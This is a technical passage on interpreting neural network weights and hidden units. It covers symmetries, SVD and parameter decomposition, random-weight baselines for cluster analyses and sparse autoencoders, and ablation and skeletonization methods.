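These features are useful because they make simple rules possible. For example, the father of a middle-aged person is old, and the father of an Italian is Italian. Hinton calls such rules micro-inferences, and his 1986 paper describes how a unit could implement one. The unit would become active when the first person is old and the relationship (such as "has-husband") requires both people to be about the same age. It would then activate the feature "old" for the second person. If the network learned enough about a new person, Jane, to represent her as old, it would predict that her husband is old too, even without any training examples about him.

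Hinton also suggests a way to avoid arguing about whether the network really understands "old". We can list the people for whom a unit is active, which is a fact about the network, instead of interpreting the unit with a label such as "generation". Each unit then divides the people into two groups, and in a good representation these divisions help to express the regularities of the domain. Units with intermediate activations, such as the generation unit, don't divide people so neatly, and Hinton treats clear-cut groups as an idealisation.

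#### Why this diagram is so readable

Much of the diagram's clarity comes from the input coding, which turns on only one person's input unit at a time. The summed input to each of the six hidden units is then just the weight from that person plus the unit's bias, so the diagram is nearly a table of the hidden units' responses to all 24 people. In NETtalk, by contrast, seven input units are on at once, one for each position in the window, so a hidden unit's response depends on the sum of seven weights.

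Weights are also easiest to read at the edges of the network. An analyst can interpret the six person units because their inputs have names, and the last six hidden units from their weights to the named output units. The 12 central units connect only to other hidden units, so the analyst has to interpret them using the labels already given to their neighbours, and any mistake in those labels carries over.

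Rumelhart and colleagues also changed the training procedure to make the weights easier to interpret. After every update they reduced each weight by 0.2%, a procedure called weight decay. A weight stays large only if the error keeps pushing it up as fast as the decay pulls it down. With the learning rate of 0.01 and the momentum of 0.9 that they used for nearly all the training, the two balance when

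w ≈ −50 ∂E/∂w

So if a weight settles at 2, reducing it slightly would increase the error at a rate of 0.04 per unit of weight. This is why they say that a weight's final size indicates its usefulness. However, the size only reflects the effect of small changes, and removing the weight entirely could have a much larger or smaller effect than this rate suggests.

Decay also removes most of the trace of the random starting weights. Over 1,500 sweeps, a weight that received no correction would shrink to about 5% of its initial value. Finally, they counted the error as zero once an output that should be on exceeded 0.8, or one that should be off fell below 0.2. An output of 0.8 needs a summed input of only 1.4, compared with 4.6 for an output of 0.99, so training did not require very large weights.

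### Multiplying weights by inputs

When many inputs are active at once, one solution is to combine the weights with the inputs before looking for patterns. Gorman and Sejnowski (1988), in *Analysis of Hidden Units in a Layered Network*, did this for a network that classifies sonar targets, then clustered the results. The network receives 60 numbers describing a sonar return and has two output units, one for a cylinder and one for a rock. They trained versions with 0, 2, 3, 6, 12 and 24 hidden units.

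The version without hidden units has only 120 weights, and they are easy to read. For each of the 60 inputs, the analyst can subtract the weight to "rock" from the weight to "cylinder" to see which answer the input favours. With 24 hidden units there are 1,488 weights, and whether a given input favours "cylinder" or "rock" can depend on the values of the other 59 inputs.

The simplest way to combine weights and inputs is to multiply them:

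pⱼᵢ = wⱼᵢ xᵢ

This is the same calculation as a contribution, applied to the connections into a hidden unit. It can show that a unit comes on for more than one reason. For example, a made-up unit has two incoming weights of 3 and a threshold of 1.5. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give it an activation of 0.82, so the two cases look identical if we examine only its activations. Clustering the products of the inputs and weights, which are (3, 0) and (0, 3), separates them.

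The products have the opposite weakness to activations, because they separate inputs that the unit treats identically, even though that difference never reaches the rest of the network. To find out what the unit passes on, an analyst still has to look at its activation and outgoing weights.

### Large weights that do nothing

In the four-input example, hidden unit 3 has an output weight of 8, nearly as large as hidden unit 2's weight of 10. But unit 3's activation is constant, so we could remove the unit and lower the output unit's threshold from 9.25 to 5.25 without changing any output.

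A unit's output weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its activation is a better measure of how much the unit distinguishes the inputs. This gives 0.18, 1.0 and 0 for the three units. However, calculating the standard deviation requires the inputs as well as the weights.

Reading the incoming weights as well might not reveal the problem. Suppose hidden unit 3 receives two inputs through weights of 5 and −5, with a threshold of zero. It appears to detect when the first input is on and the second is off, but the weights do not show whether that ever happens. If the two inputs are always equal, the unit's summed input is always zero and its activation is always 0.5.

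Such weights can arise without any learning. Backpropagation corrects an incoming weight in proportion to the activity of its input unit:

∂E/∂wⱼᵢ = (∂E/∂sⱼ) xᵢ

If two inputs are always equal, their weights always receive equal corrections, so the difference between the weights never changes. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.3 and each receives total corrections of 2, they end at 2.3 and 1.7. The difference of 0.6 is left over from the random start and doesn't show that the unit has learned to give the first input more importance. Weight decay at the rate used for the family trees would have reduced the difference to about 0.03 after 1,500 sweeps.

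### Different weights for the same function

Even a network whose weights all matter has many equivalent versions. Researchers call the changes that lead from one version to another symmetries.

The simplest symmetry is permutation. If two hidden units in the same layer swap places along with all their connections, nothing else in the network changes. Six hidden units can be ordered in 720 ways, and NETtalk's 80 in about 7 × 10¹¹⁸. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether unit 4 in one network does the same job as unit 4 in another.

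Hidden units can also change sign. A tanh unit has an S-shaped response that runs from −1 to 1, and tanh(−s) = −tanh(s). Reversing the signs of its bias and all the weights into and out of it therefore leaves its effect on the next layer unchanged. Logistic units allow a similar reversal if the next layer's biases are adjusted to compensate. For the six person units in the family-tree network, permutations and reversals together give 720 × 64 = 46,080 equivalent sets of weights. In half of them, the colours in the nationality unit's block are swapped.

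#### Rescaling a unit

In a rectified linear unit (ReLU), multiplying the summed input by a positive number multiplies the activation by the same number. We can therefore multiply all its incoming weights and its bias by 10, divide its outgoing weights by 10, and get the same function. The following made-up unit has two inputs and no bias:

| | Original unit | Rescaled unit |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming weights | 2 and −1 | 20 and −10 |
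| Outgoing weight | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Activation for input (3, 2) | 4 | 40 |
| Contribution for input (3, 2) | 2 | 2 |
| Activation for input (1, 3) | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution for input (1, 3) | 0 | 0 |

Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's output. But the rescaled unit would look ten times as important in a Hinton diagram of the incoming weights and a tenth as important in a diagram of the outgoing weights. Its activations would be ten times larger, so it would count a hundred times as much in a squared distance between activation patterns. Only its contributions would stay the same, which is a strong argument for using them to compare ReLU units. A logistic unit can't be rescaled this way, because its activation cannot exceed 1.

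In practice, weight decay removes the scaling ambiguity. Among all the rescaled versions of a unit, it favours the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, where the incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length (the square root of their summed squares). For the unit above, this gives incoming weights of 0.95 and −0.47 and an outgoing weight of 1.06. An analyst can also rescale each unit this way after training. Permutations and sign reversals remain possible because they don't change the size of any weight.

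#### Differences that symmetry doesn't explain

Networks trained on the same problem can differ by more than symmetries. Shultz and colleagues' three networks for the two-spirals problem all learned the task, but they used between 12 and 16 hidden units. An analyst could undo differences in the order or scale of units by matching the units up, but not a difference in their number.

### Splitting a weight matrix into parts

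Instead of reading one hidden unit at a time, an analyst can treat all the weights between two layers as a single matrix and split it into simpler ones. The classic tool is singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix W as a sum:

W = σ₁ u₁ v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂ v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern over the inputs, each u is a pattern over the hidden units, and each σ is the strength of the link between a v and its paired u. The input patterns are at right angles to one another, as are the hidden patterns.

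For a small example, take two hidden units with four inputs. Hidden unit 1 has weights 2, 2, 1 and 1, and hidden unit 2 has weights 2, 2, −1 and −1. SVD splits this matrix into two parts:

| | Weights into hidden unit 1 | Weights into hidden unit 2 | Strength σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First part | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4 |
| Second part | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, −1, −1 | 2 |

The first two inputs drive both hidden units in the same direction, and the last two drive them in opposite directions. This pattern can't be seen from either hidden unit alone, because each combines both effects.

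SVD also handles some of the symmetries. Permuting the hidden units or reversing their signs changes the hidden patterns in the same way but leaves the strengths and input patterns unchanged. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes both, so it makes sense to balance the incoming and outgoing weights before applying SVD.

DeMetz and Brooks (1993) trained networks on simulated target signatures and noise. They drew contour plots of the weights from the inputs to the hidden layer at different stages of training, which clearly showed features developing in response to the signatures. They then applied SVD to the same weights. Simulated signals suit this kind of work because the experimenter knows exactly which patterns the weights should reflect.

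#### Using the inputs to choose the parts

SVD chooses its parts by their strength and by the requirement that they be at right angles. A network has no need to organise its computation in this way. Moreover, if two parts are equally strong, SVD cannot decide between different ways of splitting them. Consider a layer that simply copies two inputs to two linear hidden units, so that its weight matrix is

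W = [1 0; 0 1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. We can split it by input, into [1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1]. We can equally well split it into [½ ½; ½ ½] and [½ −½; −½ ½]. Both pairs add up to W, and both are valid singular value decompositions.

If only one input is ever on at a time, the first split is a simpler account of what happens on any one input, because it needs just one of its parts each time. With the second split, the input (1, 0) produces (½, ½) from one part and (½, −½) from the other, and the network has to add the two to get the correct output, (1, 0).

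Parameter decomposition turns this idea into a method for whole networks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and other groups have worked on it since 2025. The method aims to split a network's weights into simple parts that add up to the whole, so that the network needs only a few of them for any one input. Each part can then be read as one piece of the network's mechanism, even if it is spread over many units.

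The method has to search for such parts, whereas SVD calculates its answer directly. The result also depends on the inputs used in the search. If the sample never includes a case that separates two mechanisms, the method can merge them into one part. Reading weights is convenient mainly because it requires no inputs. Parameter decomposition gives up that convenience to avoid mistaking a large weight for a useful one.

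### Grouping units by their connections

Another way to simplify a network is to look for groups of units that connect strongly to one another and weakly to the rest. Filan and colleagues grouped units in this way. The analyst treats the network as a graph in which each unit is a point and each connection is a line whose strength is the absolute value of its weight. A common measure of how well a division into groups A and B works is the normalised cut:

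N = cut / vol(A) + cut / vol(B)

Here "cut" is the total strength of the lines between the two groups, and vol(A) is the total strength of each unit's lines, summed over all the units in A. A low value means the groups are nearly separate. Dividing by the volumes prevents the method from simply splitting off one weakly connected unit.

The following made-up network has two inputs, two ReLU hidden units and two outputs. The last column shows the same network after multiplying the weights into hidden unit 1 by 10 and dividing the weights out of it by 10.

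| Connection | Original weight | Rescaled weight |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden 1 | 4 | 40 |
| Input 2 to hidden 1 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Input 1 to hidden 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input 2 to hidden 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Hidden 1 to output 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Hidden 1 to output 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Hidden 2 to output 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Hidden 2 to output 2 | 4 | 4 |

The original weights appear to form two channels, one from input 1 through hidden unit 1 to output 1, and the other from input 2 through hidden unit 2 to output 2. The strength between the channels is 2 and each channel has a volume of 16, so N is 2/16 + 2/16 = 0.25.

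After rescaling, the same division gives 0.37. Grouping both inputs with hidden unit 1 and both outputs with hidden unit 2 now does better, at 0.34. The method therefore no longer finds the two channels, even though the network computes exactly the same function. Balancing each hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights beforehand would avoid this particular error.

Even with balanced weights, the groups describe only how the units are connected. Two units may be grouped because they constantly exchange strong signals, or because they are joined by large weights that carry no signal on the actual inputs. Taking absolute values also discards the signs of the weights, so a unit that inhibits another is grouped with it as readily as one that excites it. That is reasonable for finding which units interact, but it doesn't show what the group computes.

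### Training networks with few weights

These methods all try to simplify a network's weights after training. The alternative is to train the network so that its weights are easy to read. Weight decay was a mild version of this, since it shrinks unnecessary weights without removing them. A stricter approach forces most weights to be exactly zero, and OpenAI described language models trained this way in November 2025.

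A unit with five nonzero incoming weights can often be described in a sentence, while a unit with 1,000 can combine its inputs in ways that no diagram makes clear. The zeros also let researchers trace a circuit, meaning the set of units and connections that carries out a particular task, because they remove most of the possible paths through the network.

Sparse weights also discourage the network from spreading a computation over many units. In the copying example, the split by input corresponds to a network with two nonzero weights. If a further linear layer follows, we can rotate the hidden units by 45° and adjust that layer to compensate. The network still computes the same function, but all four incoming weights are now nonzero. A limit on the number of nonzero weights rules out the rotated version but still allows permutations and rescalings, because they don't change that number.

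A layer in which most weights are zero has to be larger to have as many nonzero weights as a fully connected one. A fully connected layer from 100 units to 100 units has 10,000 weights. If only 1% of the weights can be nonzero, the layer needs 1,000 units on each side to have 10,000 nonzero weights, and its full weight matrix then has a million entries. Unless the hardware can skip the zeros, the computer has to multiply by every entry.

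The resulting explanation also applies only to the sparse network. An ordinary dense network trained on the same text may solve the same task differently, as the networks of Shultz and colleagues did, so researchers still have to test whether a circuit found in the sparse model also exists in the dense one.

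## Does the structure come from learning, from the data or from the architecture?

Researchers usually read a sensible cluster tree as evidence of what a network has learned. The same tree could also appear because the network's architecture groups inputs that way before any training, or because the groups are already present in the data. By 1994 there was evidence for both explanations.

### Clusters in a network that had learned nothing

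*The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (Kolen, 1994) tested the architectural explanation on the Reber grammar, the small artificial grammar that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues had used. The grammar generates strings of letters by moving between numbered states, and each state allows only certain letters to come next. A network therefore needs to track the current state to predict the next letter.

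Kolen built a recurrent network with two hidden units, drew its weights at random from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and never trained it. He then ran all the Reber strings of up to eight letters through it. The hidden patterns formed clear clusters, in which strings with the same last two letters lay together. Those two letters nearly always determine the state of the grammar, so the clusters also matched the states. (Kolen writes that they always determine it, but in his own cluster tree the pair PV leads to two different states.)

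Kolen says that Servan-Schreiber and colleagues published a tree for an untrained network in 1988, and that its patterns clustered by the most recent letter. A year later, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland nevertheless claimed that training on the prediction task produced the clustering. Kolen disagrees and calls the clustering "a property independent of its training".

The untrained network did not represent the grammar in any useful sense. Kolen also fed it random letters, and the resulting patterns covered much the same regions as those for grammatical strings. An output unit would therefore have trouble distinguishing the two kinds of string.

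### Why shrinking maps produce clusters

Each letter has a fixed code, so it always changes the hidden layer according to the same rule:

h(t + 1) = g(W h(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the hidden pattern before the letter arrives, W holds the recurrent weights, g is the logistic function, and b is a list of numbers that depends only on the letter. To see what happens when the network applies such rules repeatedly, consider a made-up network with one hidden unit, no sigmoid and two letters:

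- a changes h to 0.25h
- b changes h to 0.25h + 0.75

Suppose that h can start anywhere between 0 and 1. After an a it must lie between 0 and 0.25, and after a b it must lie between 0.75 and 1. A second letter shrinks each of these ranges to a quarter of its width and moves it:

| Last two letters, in order | Range of the hidden activation |
|---|---|
| a, a | 0 to 0.0625 |
| b, a | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
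| a, b | 0.75 to 0.8125 |
| b, b | 0.9375 to 1 |

The widest gap separates strings that end in a from strings that end in b. Within each group, a smaller gap separates strings by their second-to-last letter. Two strings that share their last n letters are at most 0.25ⁿ apart, however different their beginnings. Hierarchical clustering would show this as a tree, although the two rules encode nothing about any task.

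In a real network, the logistic function's slope never exceeds ¼, so it does some of the shrinking. The hidden layer therefore shrinks every distance as long as W stretches every direction by less than a factor of four. With Kolen's two hidden units and his distribution of weights, the chance that W stretches some direction more than this is at most about 0.3%.

Kolen says that similar arguments hold for larger hidden layers, but this is assured only if the weights are smaller. A random 150 × 150 matrix whose entries have a standard deviation of 1 stretches some direction about 24-fold, so shrinking is no longer guaranteed. To guarantee it for a hidden layer the size of Elman's, the standard deviation would have to be below roughly 0.16.

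### Architectural bias

Later researchers called this effect architectural bias and paid more attention to the size of the weights. Networks usually start with small weights, and Kolen suspected that much of their training passes before the rules for different letters separate. In *Markovian Architectural Bias of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Tiňo, Čerňanský and Beňušková found instead that small weights already produce meaningful clusters before training.

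The one-unit example shows why. If we replace 0.75 with 0.1 in the rule for b, the activations settle between 0 and about 0.13. Strings ending in a lie between 0 and 0.03, and strings ending in b between 0.10 and 0.13. These are the earlier clusters on a smaller scale, so the dendrogram has the same shape. Smaller recurrent weights would make the clusters tighter relative to the gaps between them.

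Tiňo and colleagues call the clusters meaningful because they correspond to the contexts of a Markov model, which predicts the next symbol from the last few. An analyst can predict the next symbol by counting which symbols follow each cluster. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén also report that analysts can extract working predictive models from untrained networks. This makes architectural bias a more demanding baseline than chance. If a trained network predicts no better than a model built from its own untrained clusters, its hidden layer may have learned very little.

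The data still affect the clusters of an untrained network. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2003) shows that the activations form fractal clusters and that their dimension is bounded by the entropy of the source (a measure of its unpredictability), scaled by factors that depend on the network's parameters. In the one-unit example, if each letter is equally likely to be a or b, independently of the letters before it, the dimension is the entropy, ln 2, divided by ln 4, or ½. If the two letters strictly alternate, the entropy is zero and the activations settle on two points.

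#### What shrinking cannot explain

Architectural bias explains some of Elman's results better than others. He reported that every occurrence of a word stayed in that word's own branch of the tree. We would expect this from an untrained network as well, because shrinking groups patterns mainly by the current word. But random weights put different words in unrelated positions, so "cat" ends up close to "dog" only through the weaker influence of the preceding words, which is the effect that Plate described. Elman's first division, between nouns and verbs, therefore goes beyond what Kolen demonstrated, but we can't tell how far without an untrained control.

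Elman's later network is better evidence of learning. Its hidden states for sentences with singular and plural subjects stayed apart while the same three words followed in both, then came together at the main verb. If the hidden layer shrank distances fourfold at each step, those three words would have reduced the difference to a 64th. Analysts who want to show that a recurrent network has learned something should look for cases like this, where the hidden states are not grouped by the most recent inputs.

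### Feedforward networks also preserve their inputs

Kolen limits his criticism to recurrent networks and allows that the properties of feedforward networks may justify cluster analysis. This may concede too much, because although a feedforward network has no earlier inputs whose influence could shrink, a layer of random weights roughly preserves the distances between its inputs.

In an untrained network with small random weights, the logistic function is nearly a straight line over the range that the hidden units use, so each unit computes little more than a random weighted sum of the inputs. With 80 such units, as in NETtalk, squared distances between hidden patterns are typically within about 16% of those between the inputs, apart from a common scale factor. Two of NETtalk's letter windows that share their middle letter are closer at the input than they would be with different middle letters,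 so their hidden patterns also tend to be closer, even before training. In Rosenberg's analysis, consonants grouped by the letter that typically spells them, but this may simply reflect similarities already present in the inputs.

Averaging doesn't remove the problem, because in a nearly linear layer the average hidden pattern for a phoneme is close to the pattern its average input would produce. That average input lists how often each letter appears at each of the seven positions. An analyst can therefore use a table of spelling frequencies to work out much of what an untrained NETtalk would show. Rosenberg compiled part of such a table.

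### The vowel map in English spelling

Rosenberg searched a 20,000-word dictionary for the ten vowels in his factor analysis and counted how often each was spelled with a, e, i, o, u, y or another letter. Vowels that sound similar often share spellings. The vowels in "boot" and "book" are each spelled with o about half the time and with u about half the time. The vowels in "caught" and "father" are both spelled with a mixture of a and o.

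He then applied factor analysis and regression to the spelling table, as he had done with the hidden units. The last column below gives a rough chance level, which is the correlation that corresponds to the average share of variance that the same number of random predictors would explain for ten vowels.

| Source of the factors | Correlation with tongue place | Correlation with tongue height | Number of factors | Chance level |
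|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3 | 0.58 |
| Spelling frequencies | 0.95 | 0.79 | 4 | 0.67 |

Spelling alone predicts how far forward or back the tongue is about as well as the hidden units do, so NETtalk's hidden layer is not needed to explain that part of the vowel map. The hidden units predict tongue height better than spelling does, with a correlation of 0.96 against 0.79. Their advantage is larger than the difference between those figures, because 0.79 is not far above the chance level and was not statistically significant.

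The network might then have added height itself. But Rosenberg's table covers only the letter that spells the vowel, whereas the network also receives three letters on either side. He suggests that height may require information from several letters, and predicts that a network with a one-letter window would have the same difficulty. The plain frequencies of the neighbouring letters might provide that information. An untrained network would pass on those frequencies just as it passes on the middle letter, so a fair comparison would use the spelling of the whole window.

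### Word classes without a network

Finch and Chater did something similar for Elman's word classes. *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* (Thornton, 1994) describes how they took a large body of text from electronic discussion groups and counted how often particular words appeared within two places of each common word. They then clustered words with similar counts. The resulting cluster trees contained grammatical and semantic classes that closely resembled Elman's and were sometimes better.

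Thornton concludes that cluster analyses like Elman's mainly describe the statistics of the training environment rather than the network. This worries him because many researchers hoped that cluster trees would link the low-level workings of networks to the symbols and concepts of classical AI. If a network only samples a statistic that anyone could count, the fact that it is a network seems to explain little. He allows that the evidence covers just one domain and one kind of network.

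The conclusion doesn't quite follow. A body of text contains many statistics, and which of them the hidden layer reflects depends on the network. Finch and Chater took the resemblance as a sign that recurrent networks pick up these statistics. The network may well have learned the structure from the text, so finding the same structure in both doesn't show that the analysis describes only the text.

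The resemblance is evidence of learning only if an untrained network doesn't show it too. Finch and Chater counted the words on both sides of each word, but Elman's network receives only the current and earlier words. The words that follow affect it only as training targets. Before training, its hidden pattern for a verb therefore can't reflect whether the verb takes an object, unless the preceding words happen to give a clue. Yet Elman's tree divided the verbs by whether they always, sometimes or never take an object. This division is probably among the best evidence of learning in the tree, even though word counts can reproduce it.

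Thornton's explanation is also hard to refute because it leaves the choice of statistic open. He lists many alternatives to Finch and Chater's counts, such as longer sequences, sequences with gaps, and counts over classes that an earlier analysis has found. An analyst could probably find a statistic among these to match almost anything a network had learned from its data. The analyst therefore has to choose the data baseline before looking at the network's tree.

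### Language models with random weights

Researchers now face the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a language model's activations as sums of a few learned directions, or features. They often judge the features by automated interpretability scores. A language model writes a description of a feature from examples of text that activate it, then uses the description to predict which other examples activate it. The feature's score rises with the accuracy of these predictions.

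Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether these scores depend on training. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- the same model at initialisation, before any training
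- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers that had the same mean and variance in each matrix
- a similar random version that kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input
- a control in which the trained model received fresh noise for every token, so that no token had a consistent vector

The noise control scored close to chance. The random models scored far closer to the trained model than to the control, and for the largest model their results overlapped with the trained model's. The gap between random and trained models was wider at the smallest sizes, which fits an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues in which the scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers.

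#### What the scores miss

The features of the random models were simpler. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represented more abstract things. In the random models it stayed low, so most features responded to a single token or a few. Only the trained models had features that responded to many tokens and also matched their descriptions well.

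Automated descriptions of features can mislead. In a random model, one feature's strongest examples were "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", so it seems to detect the token "Stark". Its automated description was about people or entities with possession or authority.

Random weights can preserve such features for much the same reason that an untrained NETtalk would preserve letters. Suppose that an input x is a sum of a few directions out of a large set, written x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

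Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but z has not, so the result is still a sum of a few directions. Heap and colleagues also found some evidence that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but left open which effect matters more.

They don't claim that sparse autoencoders learn nothing from trained models, and they discuss a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess-playing transformers than in random ones. They suggest that text differs from chess because individual words are already rare and meaningful, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. If so, comparing against random transformers matters most for language.

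#### Tests from 2026

Other measures do separate trained from random models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features directly in a model's dimensions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, trained versions of Qwen 3.5-4B, Gemma 3-4B and Mistral 7B scored 0.80, 0.76 and 0.84, while random versions scored 0.61, 0.60 and 0.68. The paper attributes the random models' above-chance scores to similarities between input embeddings that survive random projection. An unsupervised search of the random models found only one candidate feature, whose tokens included "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo" and had no meaning in common. The test used only one random seed, but the differences are large.

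Researchers can also check whether a feature reappears when they retrain the autoencoder. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 sparse autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 from different random starting points. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. Features that almost never reappeared contributed little to reconstruction or to predicting the next token, and their descriptions more often concerned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Gerasimov and colleagues warn that a feature can look interpretable without being reproducible.

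Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. This tests whether the autoencoder needs to learn its features, not whether the language model learned them. Their main baseline started from random directions and could change each one only a little. It scored close to ordinary autoencoders on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts from single features (0.69 against 0.72) and on targeted edits to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

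These baseline directions are not completely random, because training could turn each one by up to 37°, enough to give it a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction that was originally at right angles to it. Two random directions in the model's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62, and the explained variance was 0.58, compared with 0.85 for a normal autoencoder. The fixed version still did surprisingly well at detecting concepts. They suggest that with tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. They present their results as a criticism of the usual scores, not as a verdict against sparse autoencoders.

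### Comparing the three sources

An analyst who finds a meaningful grouping should look for it in the trained network, in an untrained copy and in the raw inputs:

| Where the grouping appears | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three | It was in the data, and even random weights preserve it |
| Trained and untrained networks only | The architecture produces it |
| Trained network only | Training produced it |
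| Raw inputs and trained network only | Random weights obscure it, and training kept or restored it |
| Raw inputs and untrained network only | Training removed it |

Training clearly produced the grouping of inputs in the mirror-symmetry network of Rumelhart and colleagues. The inputs 000000 and 111111 differ at every position, but the trained network gives them the same hidden pattern because both are symmetrical. A hidden unit with random weights would normally respond differently to the two, since its summed input would differ by the total of its six weights.

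The comparison works only if the analyst uses the same inputs, averages, distance and linkage each time. For a recurrent network, the raw inputs have to include the recent history, or groups that reflect only the last few symbols will seem to come from the architecture. Correlating the distances is also better than comparing the trees by eye, because two trees can look different when the underlying distances are similar.

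One untrained network isn't enough as a control, because random weights can produce an unusual grouping by chance. Weight size also matters, because training often makes weights larger, and in a recurrent network this can weaken or remove the shrinking that Kolen described. It makes sense to run one set of controls at the network's initial weights and another with random weights matched in size to the trained ones, as Heap and colleagues did.

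A grouping that existed before training can still matter to the trained network. Kolen points out that if an untrained network's hidden patterns already form separate clusters, some output function always exists that gives each cluster the right label. Training could then solve the task mainly by changing the output weights, leaving the tree of hidden patterns much the same.

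## Does the network use the structure that the analysis finds?

Training can produce a clear grouping in the hidden layer that has no effect on the output. The output weights may ignore the difference between the groups, or other contributions may cancel it. Clustering, PCA and probes show only that the hidden units carry the information. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers change the hidden activity and check whether the output changes. The usual method is ablation, which removes a hidden unit or holds its activation at the same value for every input. Older papers call this lesioning, by analogy with brain damage.

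### Ablating the units of the four-input network

In the four-input example, hidden unit 1 clearly separates A and B from C and D, and it dominates the cluster tree. The table shows the summed input to the output unit after ablating each hidden unit in two ways. The sum should be above zero for A and C and below zero for B and D.

| Change | A | B | C | D | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
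| None | 1.2 | −0.85 | 0.85 | −1.2 | None |
| Unit 1 set to zero | 0.75 | −1.25 | 0.75 | −1.25 | None |
| Unit 1 fixed at its mean | 1.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | None |
| Unit 2 set to zero | −4.8 | −4.85 | −5.15 | −5.2 | A and C |
| Unit 2 fixed at its mean | 0.2 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.2 | B and C |
| Unit 3 set to zero | −2.8 | −4.85 | −3.15 | −5.2 | A and C |
| Unit 3 fixed at its mean | 1.2 | −0.85 | 0.85 | −1.2 | None |

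Removing unit 1 causes no errors. It changes the sums slightly, so unit 1 affects how strongly the output unit responds, but never whether the output unit is on.

With unit 2 fixed at its mean, the output unit turns on for A and B and stays off for C and D, which matches the grouping in the cluster tree. The information in unit 1 was already reaching the output unit, but it determines the output only when unit 2 is held constant.

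Unit 3 always has the same value, so fixing it at its mean changes nothing. Setting it to zero turns every output off, but only because this removes a constant 4 that the threshold is set to allow for. An analyst who tried only zero would wrongly conclude that unit 3 matters about as much as unit 2.

#### What to put in place of the activation

As with the baselines for contributions, zero suits questions about damage, and the mean suits questions about differences between inputs. But the mean can be a value that the unit never takes. For example, Unit 2 has a mean of 0.5 but is always at 0.4 or 0.6.

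Another option is to replace a unit's activation with its value on a different input. If we swap unit 2's values between A and B, and between C and D, all four outputs reverse, whereas fixing the unit at its mean changed only two. Each unit still has a realistic value, but the combination may be unrealistic, since no input produces A's value for unit 1 together with B's value for unit 2.

Neither replacement is consistently less harmful in real networks. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that fixing channels of an image classifier at their means did more harm than setting them to zero. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, found a similar result in the last block of the language model Mistral 7B. Skipping the block's MLP raised perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by 3.05, while replacing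 the MLP's output with its average raised it by 4.51. The image classifier result may be due to ReLU units often being at zero, so that fixing them at their means adds activity on inputs that normally produce none.

The choice often matters less when researchers remove many neurons together. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares the two replacements on sets of neurons in several language models. The correlations between the resulting drops in accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.98. The main exceptions were in two versions of Llama-3.2-3B, where the neurons found by one selection method seemed clearly less necessary under mean ablation.

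### Skeletonization

Mozer and Smolensky made ablation into a procedure for simplifying networks, which they called skeletonization. Mozer and Smolensky define the relevance of unit j as the increase in error when the unit is missing:

ρⱼ = E(without unit j) − E(with unit j)

Measuring this directly requires a separate pass through the training data for every unit. They avoid the extra passes by giving each unit an imaginary gate αⱼ, which multiplies its activation before it reaches the next layer. The unit works normally when αⱼ = 1 and has no effect when αⱼ = 0. If the error changes at a steady rate as the gate closes, its slope at αⱼ = 1 is enough to predict the whole change:

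ρⱼ ≈ −∂E/∂αⱼ

Backpropagation can calculate this slope for all the units at once. The gates never actually move.

For this calculation, Mozer and Smolensky measure error by the absolute difference between desired and actual outputs, Σ|d − y|, even though they train the network on squared errors. The slope of a squared error shrinks towards zero as an output approaches its target, so squared error would make a unit look irrelevant just because the network had learned to use that unit well.

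With the absolute error, the approximation has a simple form for hidden units that connect directly to one output unit:

ρⱼ ≈ Σₐ (2d(a) − 1) y(a)(1 − y(a)) vⱼ hⱼ(a)

This is the sum of Sanger's signed contributions, each multiplied by the slope of the output unit's logistic curve. In the four-input example it gives these values:

| Hidden unit | Relevance by setting the unit to zero | Approximate relevance |
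|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |

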